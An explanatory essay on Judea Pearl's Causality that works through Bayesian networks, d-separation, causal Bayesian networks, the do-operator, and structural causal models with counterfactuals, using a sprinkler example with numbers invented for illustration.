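# Structural causal models and causal graphs in Judea Pearl's Causality

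## Directed graphs, Bayesian networks and d-separation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Causality* in 2000 and a second edition in 2009. The book is about the cause–effect relationships that most sciences look for. In the *Preface to the First Edition*, Pearl poses two fundamental questions, the first of which is what empirical evidence is required to legitimately infer cause and effect. His answer is based on the structural causal model, which joins a set of equations to a graph. Pearl and others developed these graphs in the 1980s as a compact way for artificial intelligence systems to store and update probabilities, a use that does not require interpreting them causally.

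### Conditional independence and the factorisation

A probability, for Pearl, is a degree of belief that changes as evidence comes in. Some evidence makes no difference. X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X. In symbols,

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values x, y, z with P(y, z) > 0.

Each letter may stand for one variable or a set of variables, and when Z is empty, the definition reduces to ordinary independence. In the tutorial *D-separation*, Scheines gives the example of a theory in which blood sugar affects stomach acidity, which affects hunger. If the theory is right, blood sugar and hunger are associated in the whole population but independent among people with the same acidity.

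Each graph has one node for each variable and arrows between some pairs of nodes. A *path* is a route along the arrows, in either direction, that visits no node twice. In a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), no route that follows the direction of the arrows returns to its start. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, its *descendants* are the nodes you can reach from it by following the arrows, and its *ancestors* are the nodes from which you can reach it.

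Graph and probability meet in a product formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* gives a short derivation. Number the variables so that parents always come before their children. The chain rule of probability then allows anyone to write the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every combination of values, as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

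This holds for every distribution and saves nothing, since the last factors depend on nearly all the variables. But suppose that each variable is independent of its other predecessors given its parents. Everything except the parents then drops out from behind each bar:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. A DAG together with a distribution that factorises in this way is a *Bayesian network*, a name that Pearl coined in 1985, and the distribution is then *compatible* with the graph. There is also a more concrete way to think of compatibility. Go through the variables in order and pick each value at random, with odds that depend only on the values already picked for its parents. The distributions that such a procedure can generate are exactly the compatible ones.

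### The sprinkler network

The first chapter of *Causality*, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, illustrates all this with a garden path. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and the wetness of the pavement affects whether it is slippery. The arrows therefore run

season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet, sprinkler → wet, wet → slippery,

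and the joint distribution is

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

Pearl's version has four seasons, but with only two, dry and rainy, all five variables have two values. A full table of the joint distribution then has 32 entries, of which 31 are free because they must add up to 1. The network requires only 11 numbers: one for the season, two for rain, two for the sprinkler, four for the pavement and two for slipperiness. The gap widens quickly as variables are added. Thirty two-valued variables would require a table of more than a billion entries, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents requires at most 240 numbers.

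The following figures are invented for illustration. The two seasons are equally likely, and the pavement is wet exactly when it rains, the sprinkler is on, or both.

| | Dry season | Rainy season |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the season | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rain | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the sprinkler is on | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the pavement is wet (calculated) | 0.82 | 0.64 |

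The last row follows from the others. In the dry season the pavement stays dry only if it does not rain and the sprinkler is off, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

### The d-separation test

The factorisation rests on a short list of independences, one for each variable, but many more follow from that list. Deriving them by algebra is laborious in all but small graphs. Scheines traces the problem to the biologist Sewall Wright, who combined graphs with linear statistical models in the early 1930s. Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock solved it for several particular graphs in the 1950s and 1960s. In the mid-1980s Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma found a test that works for all DAGs, which they called *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional").

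The test looks at every path between two variables and at the three ways in which a path can run through a middle node m:

- a *chain*, i → m → j;
- a *fork*, i ← m → j;
- a *collider*, i → m ← j, where two arrows meet head to head.

A set of nodes Z *blocks* a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between a node in X and a node in Y.

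Two paths connect rain and the sprinkler, one through the season (a fork) and one through the wet pavement (a collider). When Z is empty, the collider blocks its path but the fork is open, so rain and the sprinkler are not d-separated. They are also dependent in the invented figures, where the probability of rain is 0.35 overall but about 0.16 when the sprinkler is on, because a running sprinkler is a sign of the dry season.

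Now let Z contain only the season, which is the fork's middle node. This blocks the path through the fork. The collider still blocks the other path because neither "wet" nor its descendant "slippery" is in Z. The season therefore d-separates rain from the sprinkler. In the dry season, for example, the probability of rain is 0.1 whether the sprinkler is on or off.

Adding the wet pavement to Z undoes the separation. The fork remains blocked, but the collider is now open, so rain and the sprinkler, which are independent given the season, become dependent once the state of their common effect is also known. Suppose it is the dry season and the pavement is wet. Rain always wets the pavement, so the probability of rain is 0.1 / 0.82, or about 0.12. If the sprinkler is on, it accounts for the wetness by itself, and the probability of rain drops back to 0.1. If the sprinkler is off, only rain can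 have wetted the pavement, and the probability rises to 1.

Many people find this surprising. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students who have either high grades or special musical talent. Grades and talent will be negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated in the general population. Statisticians call this pattern selection bias or Berkson's paradox, and artificial intelligence researchers call it the "explaining away" effect. Scheines credits the philosopher David Papineau, writing in 1985, with first understanding the case of a common effect. That seems too late, since Berkson's paper dates from 1946, although Scheines may mean that Papineau was the first to understand its place in a theory of causal graphs.

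The clause about descendants is less obvious, and according to Scheines no one had understood it before Pearl and his colleagues. It is needed because a descendant of the collider is evidence about the collider. Suppose the pavement can be slippery only when it is wet. Anyone who slips then knows that it is wet, and in the dry season the same three probabilities of rain apply (0.12, then 0.1 or 1). If slipperiness were a less reliable sign of wetness, the effect would be weaker but would not vanish.

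Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues, in *Independence properties of directed markov fields*, give another, equivalent test for whether Z d-separates X from Y. One keeps only the nodes in X, Y and Z and their ancestors, then joins every pair of nodes that share a child in the remaining graph, and then drops the arrowheads. Z d-separates X from Y in the original graph if and only if every path from X to Y in the resulting undirected graph passes through Z.

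If Z is the season, the deletion removes "wet" and "slippery" and leaves only the path rain – season – sprinkler, which the season blocks. If Z also contains "wet", then "wet" stays in the graph. Rain and sprinkler are its parents, so the method joins them with an edge, and Z cannot separate them. The same happens if Z contains "slippery" instead of "wet", because "wet" is an ancestor of "slippery" and so also stays. The method therefore needs no special rule about colliders or their descendants. Some people find it easier to use by hand for that reason, though it requires a new graph for each question.

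### What the test guarantees

A two-part theorem connects the d-separation test to probability. If Z d-separates X from Y in a DAG, X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the DAG. If Z does not d-separate them, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one compatible distribution. Logicians would call the first part soundness and the second completeness.

Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a paper that dates from 1988 and went online in 2013, prove soundness. They start from the list of independences behind the factorisation, with one entry per variable: given its parents, the variable is independent of all earlier ones. They then use four laws that conditional independence always obeys, here with Z as the background knowledge:

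- *Symmetry*: if Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
- *Decomposition*: if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then so is each alone.
- *Weak union*: if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then Y remains irrelevant after one learns W.
- *Contraction*: if Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X after one learns Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.

The proof adds the variables one at a time, in order, and shows at each stage that every separation in the enlarged graph follows from the list by these laws. Because the laws hold for all probability distributions, the guarantee has no exceptions.

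For the proof of completeness, Verma and Pearl cite a companion paper by Geiger and Pearl, *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013), also from 1988. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013), another older paper that went online that year, Meek points out that the original proof relied on Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, so it did not cover discrete variables such as those in the sprinkler network. In 1990, Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended the result to discrete variables by showing that, for each failed separation, they could construct a discrete distribution with the corresponding dependence. Meek proves that a single discrete distribution can have all these dependences at once. Such a distribution is *faithful* to the graph, meaning that it has the independences that d-separation identifies and no others.

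Pearl notes that without d-separation, variables are dependent in almost all compatible distributions, a much stronger result than dependence in at least one. The sprinkler network shows why. Nothing blocks the paths from season to wet pavement through rain and through the sprinkler, and with the invented figures the pavement is wet with probability 0.82 in the dry season and 0.64 in the rainy one. The rainy season brings more rain but less sprinkling, so the two influences work in opposite directions. They would cancel if the sprinkler were on in the rainy season with probability 0.55 instead of 0.1. The pavement would then be wet with probability 0.82 in both seasons, and season and wetness would be independent despite the two open paths. If the other figures stay the same, any value other than 0.55 makes season and wetness dependent.

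Meek's proof generalises the point. An independence that d-separation does not imply can hold only if the network's parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation, and the solutions of that equation have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, just as a line has no area. A graph has only finitely many such independences, so all the exceptions together still have zero volume. If the parameters are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful network is therefore zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without measuring volume. It proves that the faithful networks form an open and dense set, meaning that a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful, and that there are faithful networks arbitrarily close to any unfaithful one. The proof mixes a small amount of a faithful network into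 the given one and shows that every accidental independence disappears.

Near-cancellation is not rare, even though exact cancellation may be, and Meek suggests that near violations are the real issue for anyone who wants to learn a graph from data. If the sprinkler's probability is 0.54, the pavement is wet with probability 0.816 in the rainy season and 0.82 in the dry season. Season and wetness are dependent, but detecting the difference reliably would take roughly a hundred thousand observations in each season.

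The other reason is that "almost all" assumes the probabilities could have taken any values, but some mechanisms are deterministic. In the invented distribution, rain and sprinkler determine whether the pavement is wet, so once both are known, learning that it is wet cannot change the probability that it is slippery. Wet and slippery are therefore independent given rain and sprinkler, although an arrow joins them and no set of nodes can d-separate them. This makes the distribution one of the exceptions. It also shows why Pearl calls a variable's parents unique only when every combination of values has positive probability. Here, either "wet" alone or "rain" and "sprinkler" together could serve as the parents of "slippery".

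This does not affect soundness, and Verma and Pearl describe an extended test for graphs with such deterministic nodes, which also counts a path as blocked if Z fixes the value of a node on it. But unfaithful distributions are rare only as measured by volume in a space of parameters. Concluding that they are rare in the world requires the further assumption that the parameters of real systems are not especially likely to take the exceptional values.

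### Two machine-checked results

Two works from 2026 re-examine the theorem with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Sargsyan (2026) verifies soundness in the system Cubical Agda, for distributions with finitely many outcomes. The result covers every finite DAG and arbitrary sets X, Y and Z, but only in what Sargsyan calls the interventional form, where someone sets the variables in Z from outside. Pearl's theorem is about observing those variables. In a chain a → b → c, observing b usually changes the probability of a, by Bayes' rule, while setting b does not. For observation, Sargsyan verifies only the chain, the fork and the collider, with other variables allowed around them. Observation is harder to formalise because conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence, and the proof must establish that this is not zero. Sargsyan does not cover completeness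 or continuous distributions. These limits don't cast doubt on the theorem, which has had an ordinary proof since 1988, but they mean that this work machine-checks only part of it.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, find the path rules unintuitive and ask why a theory of cause and effect should need probability to justify them, since purely deterministic systems also have causes. In their setting, a function determines each variable's value from its parents' values and its own unobserved background term. They define *semantic separation* by a procedure of disturbance and repair.

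Suppose that it is the dry season, it is raining, the sprinkler is off and the pavement is wet, and that season and wetness must keep their values. If the background terms behind the rain change so that it stops, something else has to change to keep the pavement wet, and turning on the sprinkler does this. The change in the rain has then led to a change in the sprinkler, so the two are not semantically separated given season and wetness. If only the season has to keep its value, the pavement can dry and the sprinkler stays off.

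In general, the disturbance may alter only the background terms of the first variable and of ancestors whose influence reaches it without passing through Z. Each repair is subject to a similar limit, and there may be several in a row. Two variables are semantically separated given Z if no such sequence, under any choice of functions, ends with a change in the second variable. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when Z d-separates the two variables, and their proof is fully checked in the proof assistant Rocq. Accidental cancellation does not affect the result, because a single choice of functions that transmits the change is enough to break the separation.

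On this account, the collider rule holds because fixing a common effect forces its causes to compensate for each other, an explanation that is arguably easier to grasp than the rule itself. The result also provides a way to refute a graph by experiment. If an experimenter could disturb one variable and make the repairs exactly as prescribed, and a variable that the graph separates from it still changed, the graph would be wrong. If no such variable changed, the graph could still be wrong, because the real system's functions may happen to hide the error. Zhang and colleagues also leave probability and statistics to future work, so their result does not replace the theorem of Verma, Geiger and Pearl for anyone who has data but not full control over the system.

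## How Pearl turned Bayesian networks into causal models

The d-separation theorem is about probabilities, and Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the early 1980s for probabilistic reasoning. Artificial intelligence systems had to predict effects from causes and diagnose causes from effects, often at the same time. In the sprinkler network, this means reasoning forward from the season to the wet pavement and back from the wet pavement to rain. According to Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), the expert systems of the late 1970s had no good way to coordinate the two directions, and Bayesian networks provided one. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) presented the theory at book length and treated probability as a language for reasoning with partial belief.

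### Independence before causation

In those years Pearl treated conditional independence as more basic than causation. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) observed that people hesitate to put a number on a conditional probability but can easily say whether learning one thing would change their belief in another. He concluded that judgements of dependence are more fundamental to human reasoning than numerical probabilities, and that a graph of such dependences could represent the structure of human knowledge.

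The arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal. One can build the network by listing the variables in any order, finding the smallest set of earlier variables that makes each variable independent of the other earlier ones, and drawing arrows to it from that set. The resulting graph depends heavily on the order. Suppose several coins are tossed and a detector goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins come first in the order, the graph has one arrow from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, every pair of nodes needs an arrow, because the coins are dependent once the detector's state is known. Both graphs represent the same distribution, but nearly everyone would draw the simpler one.

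Pearl already saw in 1986 that people agree on such graphs because they order events by time and causation. But he explained this habit by its efficiency, writing that causal models are attractive "only because they provide effective data structures". On this view, a cause is a name for an extra variable that simplifies the relations among the others. For example, if you ask several strangers the time, their answers will be similar, and you will assume they all follow a standard time. Given the standard time, the answers are independent, which makes them much easier to reason about.

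In the preface to the first edition of *Causality*, Pearl places his 1988 book in an empiricist tradition that treats probabilities as the foundation of knowledge and causality as a convenient way of organising them. By the time of *Causality*, he had come to regard causal relationships as the building blocks of both physical reality and human understanding, and probabilities as surface phenomena. In a footnote to *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, he admits that he had been as guilty as his colleagues in statistics of arguing that conditional independence was central.

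In the same chapter, Pearl argues that judgements of independence are by-products of causal knowledge. People are confident that the price of beans in China is independent of the traffic in Los Angeles, even though they have no idea of the probabilities, because they know of no mechanism that connects the two. Pearl also invites the reader to build the sprinkler network in the order slippery, season, sprinkler, rain, wet. Each step requires a judgement such as whether rain depends on the sprinkler given the season and the slipperiness, which few people could make without thinking about what causes what. The resulting graph generally needs nine arrows instead of five.

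This is good evidence about how people think, but weaker evidence for the other half of Pearl's new position, that causal relationships are fundamental to physical reality. People could find causal judgements easy for the efficiency reasons he gave in 1986.

The change required little new mathematics at first. In an interview in *Causal Inference*, Pearl (2022) recalls that in the 1980s "we believed we were doing statistics, not causation", although the researchers always drew causes as parents and effects as children. What they had proved about Bayesian networks therefore carried over to causal diagrams. In the *Preface to the Fourth Printing* of his 1988 book, Pearl mentions the move from a probabilistic to a causal interpretation as a major development that he could not include.

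### Why probabilities cannot fix the arrows

If a Bayesian network represented only a probability distribution, the direction of many of its arrows would be arbitrary. Two DAGs are *observationally equivalent* if every distribution compatible with one is also compatible with the other. No amount of passive observation can then distinguish them. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if

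- they join the same pairs of nodes, whatever the direction of the arrows; and
- they have the same *unjoined colliders*, that is, colliders i → m ← j with no arrow between i and j.

Colliders matter here because they affect the independences differently from chains and forks. Suppose i and j are not joined to each other, but both are joined to m. Every set that d-separates i and j contains m if m is the middle of a chain or fork, and no such set contains m if it is a collider. Chains and forks cannot be told apart this way.

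Pearl applies the theorem to the arrow season → rain. Reversing it leaves the same pairs joined and creates no collider, because rain becomes the season's only parent, so the two graphs are equivalent. Reversing the arrow wet → slippery would make "wet" a collider between "slippery" and "rain", which are not joined, so those two graphs would not be equivalent.

Reversing the arrow between season and rain replaces P(season) × P(rain | season) with P(rain) × P(season | rain) in the formula for the joint distribution. The two products are always equal, so all 32 entries of the joint table stay the same. With the invented figures, the reversed network has a 0.35 probability of rain, and the probability of the rainy season is about 0.86 if it rains and 0.31 if it does not.

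Now suppose that someone makes it rain, perhaps by seeding clouds. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that forces X to the value x from outside, so this is do(rain). An intervention cuts the variable off from its parents, and only its descendants can respond. If the arrows represent causes, the two graphs give different predictions:

| | Original (season → rain) | Reversed (rain → season) |
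|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rainy season after seeing rain | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the rainy season after do(rain) | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Probability that the sprinkler is on after do(rain) | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The reversed graph fits the observational data perfectly, but it is absurd as a causal model because seeding clouds does not change the time of year. *Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2019), a section for a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a two-variable example. The graphs fire → smoke and smoke → fire can represent the same distribution, but putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not stop the fire. Pearl suggests choosing the arrow by asking which variable responds to the other, since knowing only that they are dependent does not determine its direction.

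### Causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network has to be right about interventions as well as observations. Its definition therefore refers to a whole family of distributions, with one for every possible intervention on any set of variables, including the ordinary distribution for no intervention at all. A DAG is a *causal Bayesian network* for the family if three conditions hold for every intervention do(X = x):

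1. The resulting distribution is compatible with the DAG.
2. The variables in X have the values x with probability 1.
3. Every other variable has the same probability given its parents as it had without the intervention, for all parental values that are consistent with x.

A formula for the effect of any intervention follows in a few lines. By condition 1, the new distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. By condition 2, the factors for the variables in X equal 1 as long as their values agree with x, so they drop out. By condition 3, the remaining factors are the ordinary ones. Hence

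P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product taken over the variables not in X,

for every combination of values v that agrees with x, while all other combinations have probability zero. Pearl calls this the *truncated factorisation*. Turning on the sprinkler, for example, deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and leaves

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet).

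In the sprinkler network with two seasons, an experimenter can leave each of the five variables alone or set it to either of its two values. The graph and its 11 numbers determine all 3⁵ = 243 resulting distributions.

The definition also rules out the reversed graph, because it implies that a variable must have the same probabilities whether its parents are observed or set. Rain is the season's only parent in the reversed graph, but the actual probability of the rainy season is 0.86 after seeing rain and 0.5 after making it rain.

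### Seeing and doing

The sprinkler itself shows how much the difference between observation and intervention can matter. Seeing it run is evidence of the dry season and lowers the probability of rain to about 0.16. Someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. The truncated factorisation gives

P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35,

the same as if no one had touched the sprinkler.

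The two calculations differ only in what they divide by. The joint probability of a dry season and a running sprinkler is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and that of a rainy season and a running sprinkler is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. To condition on seeing the sprinkler on, one divides both by the overall probability that it is on, 0.45, which gives about 0.89 for the dry season and 0.11 for the rainy one. To calculate the effect of turning it on, one divides each by the probability that it is on *in that season*, 0.8 or 0.1, which restores the probability of each season to 0.5.

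Confusing observation with intervention would also give the wrong answer about the pavement. The pavement is always wet when the sprinkler is on. When someone observes that the sprinkler is off, the probability that the pavement is wet is 0.51, because the season is then probably rainy. When someone turns the sprinkler off, the probability is only 0.35. Someone who compared only the observed cases would therefore conclude that the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet pavement by 49 percentage points, when it raises it by 65.

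The correct figure can be calculated without an experiment. With the sprinkler off, the probability of a wet pavement is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the rainy season. The correct figure is the average of these two, weighted by the overall probability of each season. Statisticians call this *adjusting* for the season. Pearl points out that for an intervention on one variable, it is enough to know and measure that variable's parents, even if the rest of the graph is unknown.

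This calculation is impossible if no one has recorded the season. Pearl shows that in this network one can adjust for rain instead, because rain blocks the path that runs from the sprinkler back through the season to the pavement. With the sprinkler off, the pavement is wet with probability 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, so weighting these values by the probability of rain again gives 0.35. Other graphs may have no such substitute, and the observed distribution may then not be enough to predict the effect.

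### Autonomy and stability

Deleting one factor and keeping the others is valid only if the intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Pearl calls this assumption *autonomy*. Each child and its parents represent a separate physical mechanism, which can be changed without changing the rest. For example, if switching the sprinkler on by hand drew enough power to shut down a heater under the pavement, the probability of a wet pavement given rain and sprinkler might change. If it did, the third condition would fail, and so would the truncated factorisation.

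Autonomy also makes a causal graph easy to revise. If the sprinkler breaks, we delete the arrow from season to sprinkler and set the probability that the sprinkler is on to zero. If the gardener starts turning the sprinkler off whenever it rains, we add an arrow from rain to sprinkler and revise the sprinkler's probabilities. Either way, only the sprinkler's table changes. In the network that starts with "slippery", a broken sprinkler would change the tables for slipperiness, season and sprinkler, a total of seven numbers instead of two.

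This is part of a more general argument of Pearl's that causal relationships are more stable than probabilistic ones. He compares two statements:

- Turning on the sprinkler would not affect the rain.
- The state of the sprinkler is independent of the state of the rain.

The statement about independence is false at first, becomes true when someone learns the season, and becomes false again when they also see that the pavement is wet. The causal statement is true throughout. Pearl's explanation is that probabilities describe what someone knows or believes, whereas causal relationships describe the world and so don't change when someone learns more about it.

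But the causal statement can also remain true when the world changes. Suppose the gardener stops paying attention to the season and runs the sprinkler with probability 0.45 all year. Rain and sprinkler become independent, and the probability of rain given that the sprinkler is running rises from 0.16 to 0.35. The probability of rain after an intervention that turns on the sprinkler remains 0.35, because the intervention overrides the gardener's usual way of deciding.

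The example suits Pearl's claim because it concerns the absence of an effect, and the size of an effect is often less stable. The sprinkler raises the probability of a wet pavement by 65 percentage points only because it rains 35% of the time, and it would make less difference in a wetter climate. A weaker version of Pearl's claim still holds, which is that causal relationships are sensitive to fewer mechanisms than probabilistic ones. This is useful to anyone who wants to apply what they learned in one place to another. For instance, a falling barometer predicts rain, but the prediction fails if someone controls the pressure around the barometer.

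### What the data do not supply

Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on at least one causal assumption that no observational study can test. Probability theory has no notation for such assumptions. It can express that symptoms and diseases are dependent, but not that symptoms do not cause diseases, which is why Pearl needs the graph and the do-operator.

The choice of variables also matters. If one leaves the season out of the sprinkler example, rain and the sprinkler are still dependent, so a graph with no connection between them would not fit the observations. But neither affects the other, so an arrow in either direction would give wrong predictions about interventions. So no DAG over the other four variables is a causal Bayesian network. The definition works only if the graph includes such common causes, and one cannot tell from the observed distribution of the four variables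 that a common cause is missing.

Experiments can test some of these assumptions. Seeding clouds would show that the reversed graph is wrong, and switching the sprinkler on and off at random would show that it has no effect on rain. But a causal Bayesian network also predicts the effects of interventions that no one has tried, and those predictions depend on autonomy and on what the person who drew the graph knows about the mechanisms.

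## Structural causal models: equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal Bayesian network represents each mechanism by a table of probabilities. A structural causal model uses a function instead and puts all the uncertainty into background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Pearl takes this view from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held in 1814 that nature's laws are deterministic and that chance only reflects our ignorance of the conditions in which they operate. Pearl argues in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* that this view matches human intuition and that functions with random inputs can reproduce any table of probabilities. His most important reason for using functions is that some ordinary ideas, such as the probability that one event happened because of another, cannot be defined without them.

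### The definition

Pearl, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, defines a causal model as a triple (U, V, F):

- U is a set of background or *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of *endogenous* variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values depend on other variables in the model.
- F is a set of functions f₁, …, fₙ, one for each endogenous variable.

Each function gives an equation

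vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the endogenous variables that directly affect Vᵢ, and uᵢ for the values of the background variables that do. Both sets must be minimal, so a variable is a parent of Vᵢ only if changing it can change the output of fᵢ while the other inputs stay the same. An arrow from each parent to Vᵢ gives the model's graph, which Pearl calls its *causal diagram*.

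If the graph has no cycles, one can solve the equations one at a time, parents before children. Each setting u of the background variables therefore fixes the value of every variable in V. Adding a probability distribution P(u) over the background settings makes the model probabilistic. The probability that some endogenous variables Y have the values y is the total probability of the settings that produce those values:

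P(y) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Y(u) = y.

The sprinkler network is easy to rewrite in this form. The background variable for rain is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. It rains if the number is below 0.1 in the dry season or below 0.6 in the rainy season. The sprinkler has its own random number, with a threshold of 0.8 in the dry season and 0.1 in the rainy season. The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, as before. If the draws are independent, the model gives exactly the probabilities in the original tables. Druzdzel and Simon proved in 1993 that every Bayesian network has a functional equivalent of this kind. In Pearl's version, the background variables represent more concrete causes, such as a broken pipe that wets the pavement in dry weather or a plastic sheet that keeps it dry in the rain.

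### Why a structural equation is not an algebraic one

Sewall Wright combined equations with arrows in 1921. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that Wright needed the arrows because algebraic equations are symmetrical. If y = βx + u describes how a disease x produces a symptom y, it can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which could be misread to mean that the symptom produces the disease. The economist Trygve Haavelmo used structural equations to simulate interventions in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 that an intervention "wipes out" an equation.

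Pearl illustrates the idea with a market for a single product:

q = b₁p + d₁i + u₁  
p = b₂q + d₂w + u₂

Here q is the quantity that households demand, p the price, i household income and w the wage rate in production. The first equation describes how consumers decide what quantity to buy, and the second how producers set the price. Price and quantity affect each other, so the graph has a cycle, but the equations still have a unique solution unless b₁b₂ = 1.

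Suppose the government fixes the price at p₀. The price equation becomes p = p₀, while the demand equation stays the same and gives q = b₁p₀ + d₁i + u₁. So b₁ is the change in demand per unit change in price *when someone controls the price*. This can be very different from the relationship observed in a free market. For example, let b₁ = −1, b₂ = 0.5 and d₁ = 1, and hold wages and the background terms constant. If income rises by 3, the two equations together imply that the price rises by 1 and the quantity by 2. An observer would see demand rise with the price, but if the government raised the price by 1 with income unchanged, demand would fall by 1.

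Suppose someone solves the demand equation for p and the price equation for q. The new pair has the same solutions as the old one, but the equation with p on the left is now the consumers' equation, so fixing the price would delete it. The producers' equation would then determine the quantity, and the model would wrongly predict that raising the price by 1 raises demand by 2. The variable on the left of a structural equation shows which equation an intervention on that variable replaces.

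The correct calculation still assumes autonomy, in this case that consumers behave the same way under price controls. They may instead hoard goods because they expect shortages. Pearl proposes adding equations for their expectations, which helps only if the modeller anticipates the problem.

### Submodels and potential responses

Let X be a set of endogenous variables in a model M. The *submodel* Mₓ is M with the functions for X replaced by the constants x. Pearl defines the effect of the intervention do(X = x) as this submodel. The *potential response* Yₓ(u) is the value of Y in the solution of Mₓ when the background variables have the values u. Pearl interprets the counterfactual phrase "the value that Y would have had, had X been x" as this potential response.

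On a dry-season day when the rain number is 0.3 and the sprinkler number is 0.5, it does not rain, the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet. The same u also determines what would have happened under other conditions. If the sprinkler had been off, the pavement would have been dry. If it had been the rainy season, it would have rained, the sprinkler would have been off, and the pavement would have been wet.

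The distribution P(u) also gives each potential response a probability:

P(Yₓ = y) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Yₓ(u) = y.

This is the definition of P(y | do(x)) in a structural model, and it agrees with the truncated factorisation when the graph is acyclic and the background variables are independent. The model also assigns probabilities to combinations of responses, such as the probability that a patient would die if treated and recover if not. It can do so because each value u of the background variables determines both responses, even though no one can observe both in the same patient.

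An intervention changes the graph as well as the equations, because it removes the arrows into the variables in X. The graph doesn't record the value x, so deleting arrows is not the same operation as replacing equations, though people often treat them as the same. Suppose that B = A + u and C = 2B, so the graph is A → B → C. After do(B = 7), one can replace B's equation and read off the new graph, or delete the arrow into B from the old graph. Both methods give B → C, but only the equations show that C is 14. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) proves that the two methods always give the same graph if the original graph contains exactly the dependencies in the functions. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

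Under Pearl's definition, the graph contains exactly those dependencies because the parent sets are minimal. But people usually draw a graph before they know the functions, so they may include arrows that the functions don't use. Deleting the arrows into the variables that an intervention sets then gives the right graph only if this removes every unused arrow. Leaving unused arrows in is a safe error, because the resulting graph may show a dependency that does not exist but never omits a real one.

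Makhija also proves that an intervention can change an outcome only if it sets the outcome itself or one of its ancestors. The converse is false. If B copies A, and Y is 1 exactly when A and B differ, then A is an ancestor of Y, but setting A never changes Y.

### The patient who was treated and died

Pearl's simplest example of what functions add to a causal Bayesian network is a clinical trial that assigns treatment at random. Half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated ones. Joe took the treatment and died. Pearl asks for the probability that Joe would have recovered without it.

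Let X = 1 stand for treatment and Y = 1 for death, and let U₁ and U₂ be independent fair coins. Pearl gives two models, both with the equation x = u₁ for treatment. They differ in the equation for death:

- *No-effect model*: y = u₂. Treatment makes no difference to anyone.
- *Two-group model*: y = xu₂ + (1 − x)(1 − u₂). Patients with u₂ = 1 die if and only if they receive the treatment, and patients with u₂ = 0 die if and only if they do not.

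| | No-effect model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each combination of treatment and outcome | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of death after do(treatment) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of death after do(no treatment) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a patient who was treated and died would have recovered untreated | 0 | 1 |

Even an infinitely large trial could not distinguish the models, yet they imply opposite answers about Joe. If some patients follow one model and some the other, the answer can be anything in between.

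Pearl calculates such answers in three steps. In the two-group model they are as follows:

1. *Abduction*: use the evidence to update P(u). Joe took the treatment, so u₁ = 1. With x = 1 the equation for death reduces to y = u₂, and Joe died, so u₂ = 1.
2. *Action*: replace the equation x = u₁ with x = 0.
3. *Prediction*: solve the modified model with the updated background values. This gives y = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so Joe would have recovered.

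In the no-effect model, abduction also gives u₂ = 1, but y = u₂ whatever the treatment, so Joe would have died anyway. A causal Bayesian network for the trial would consist of two unconnected nodes and their probabilities. It would have no background variables to update, so abduction would be impossible.

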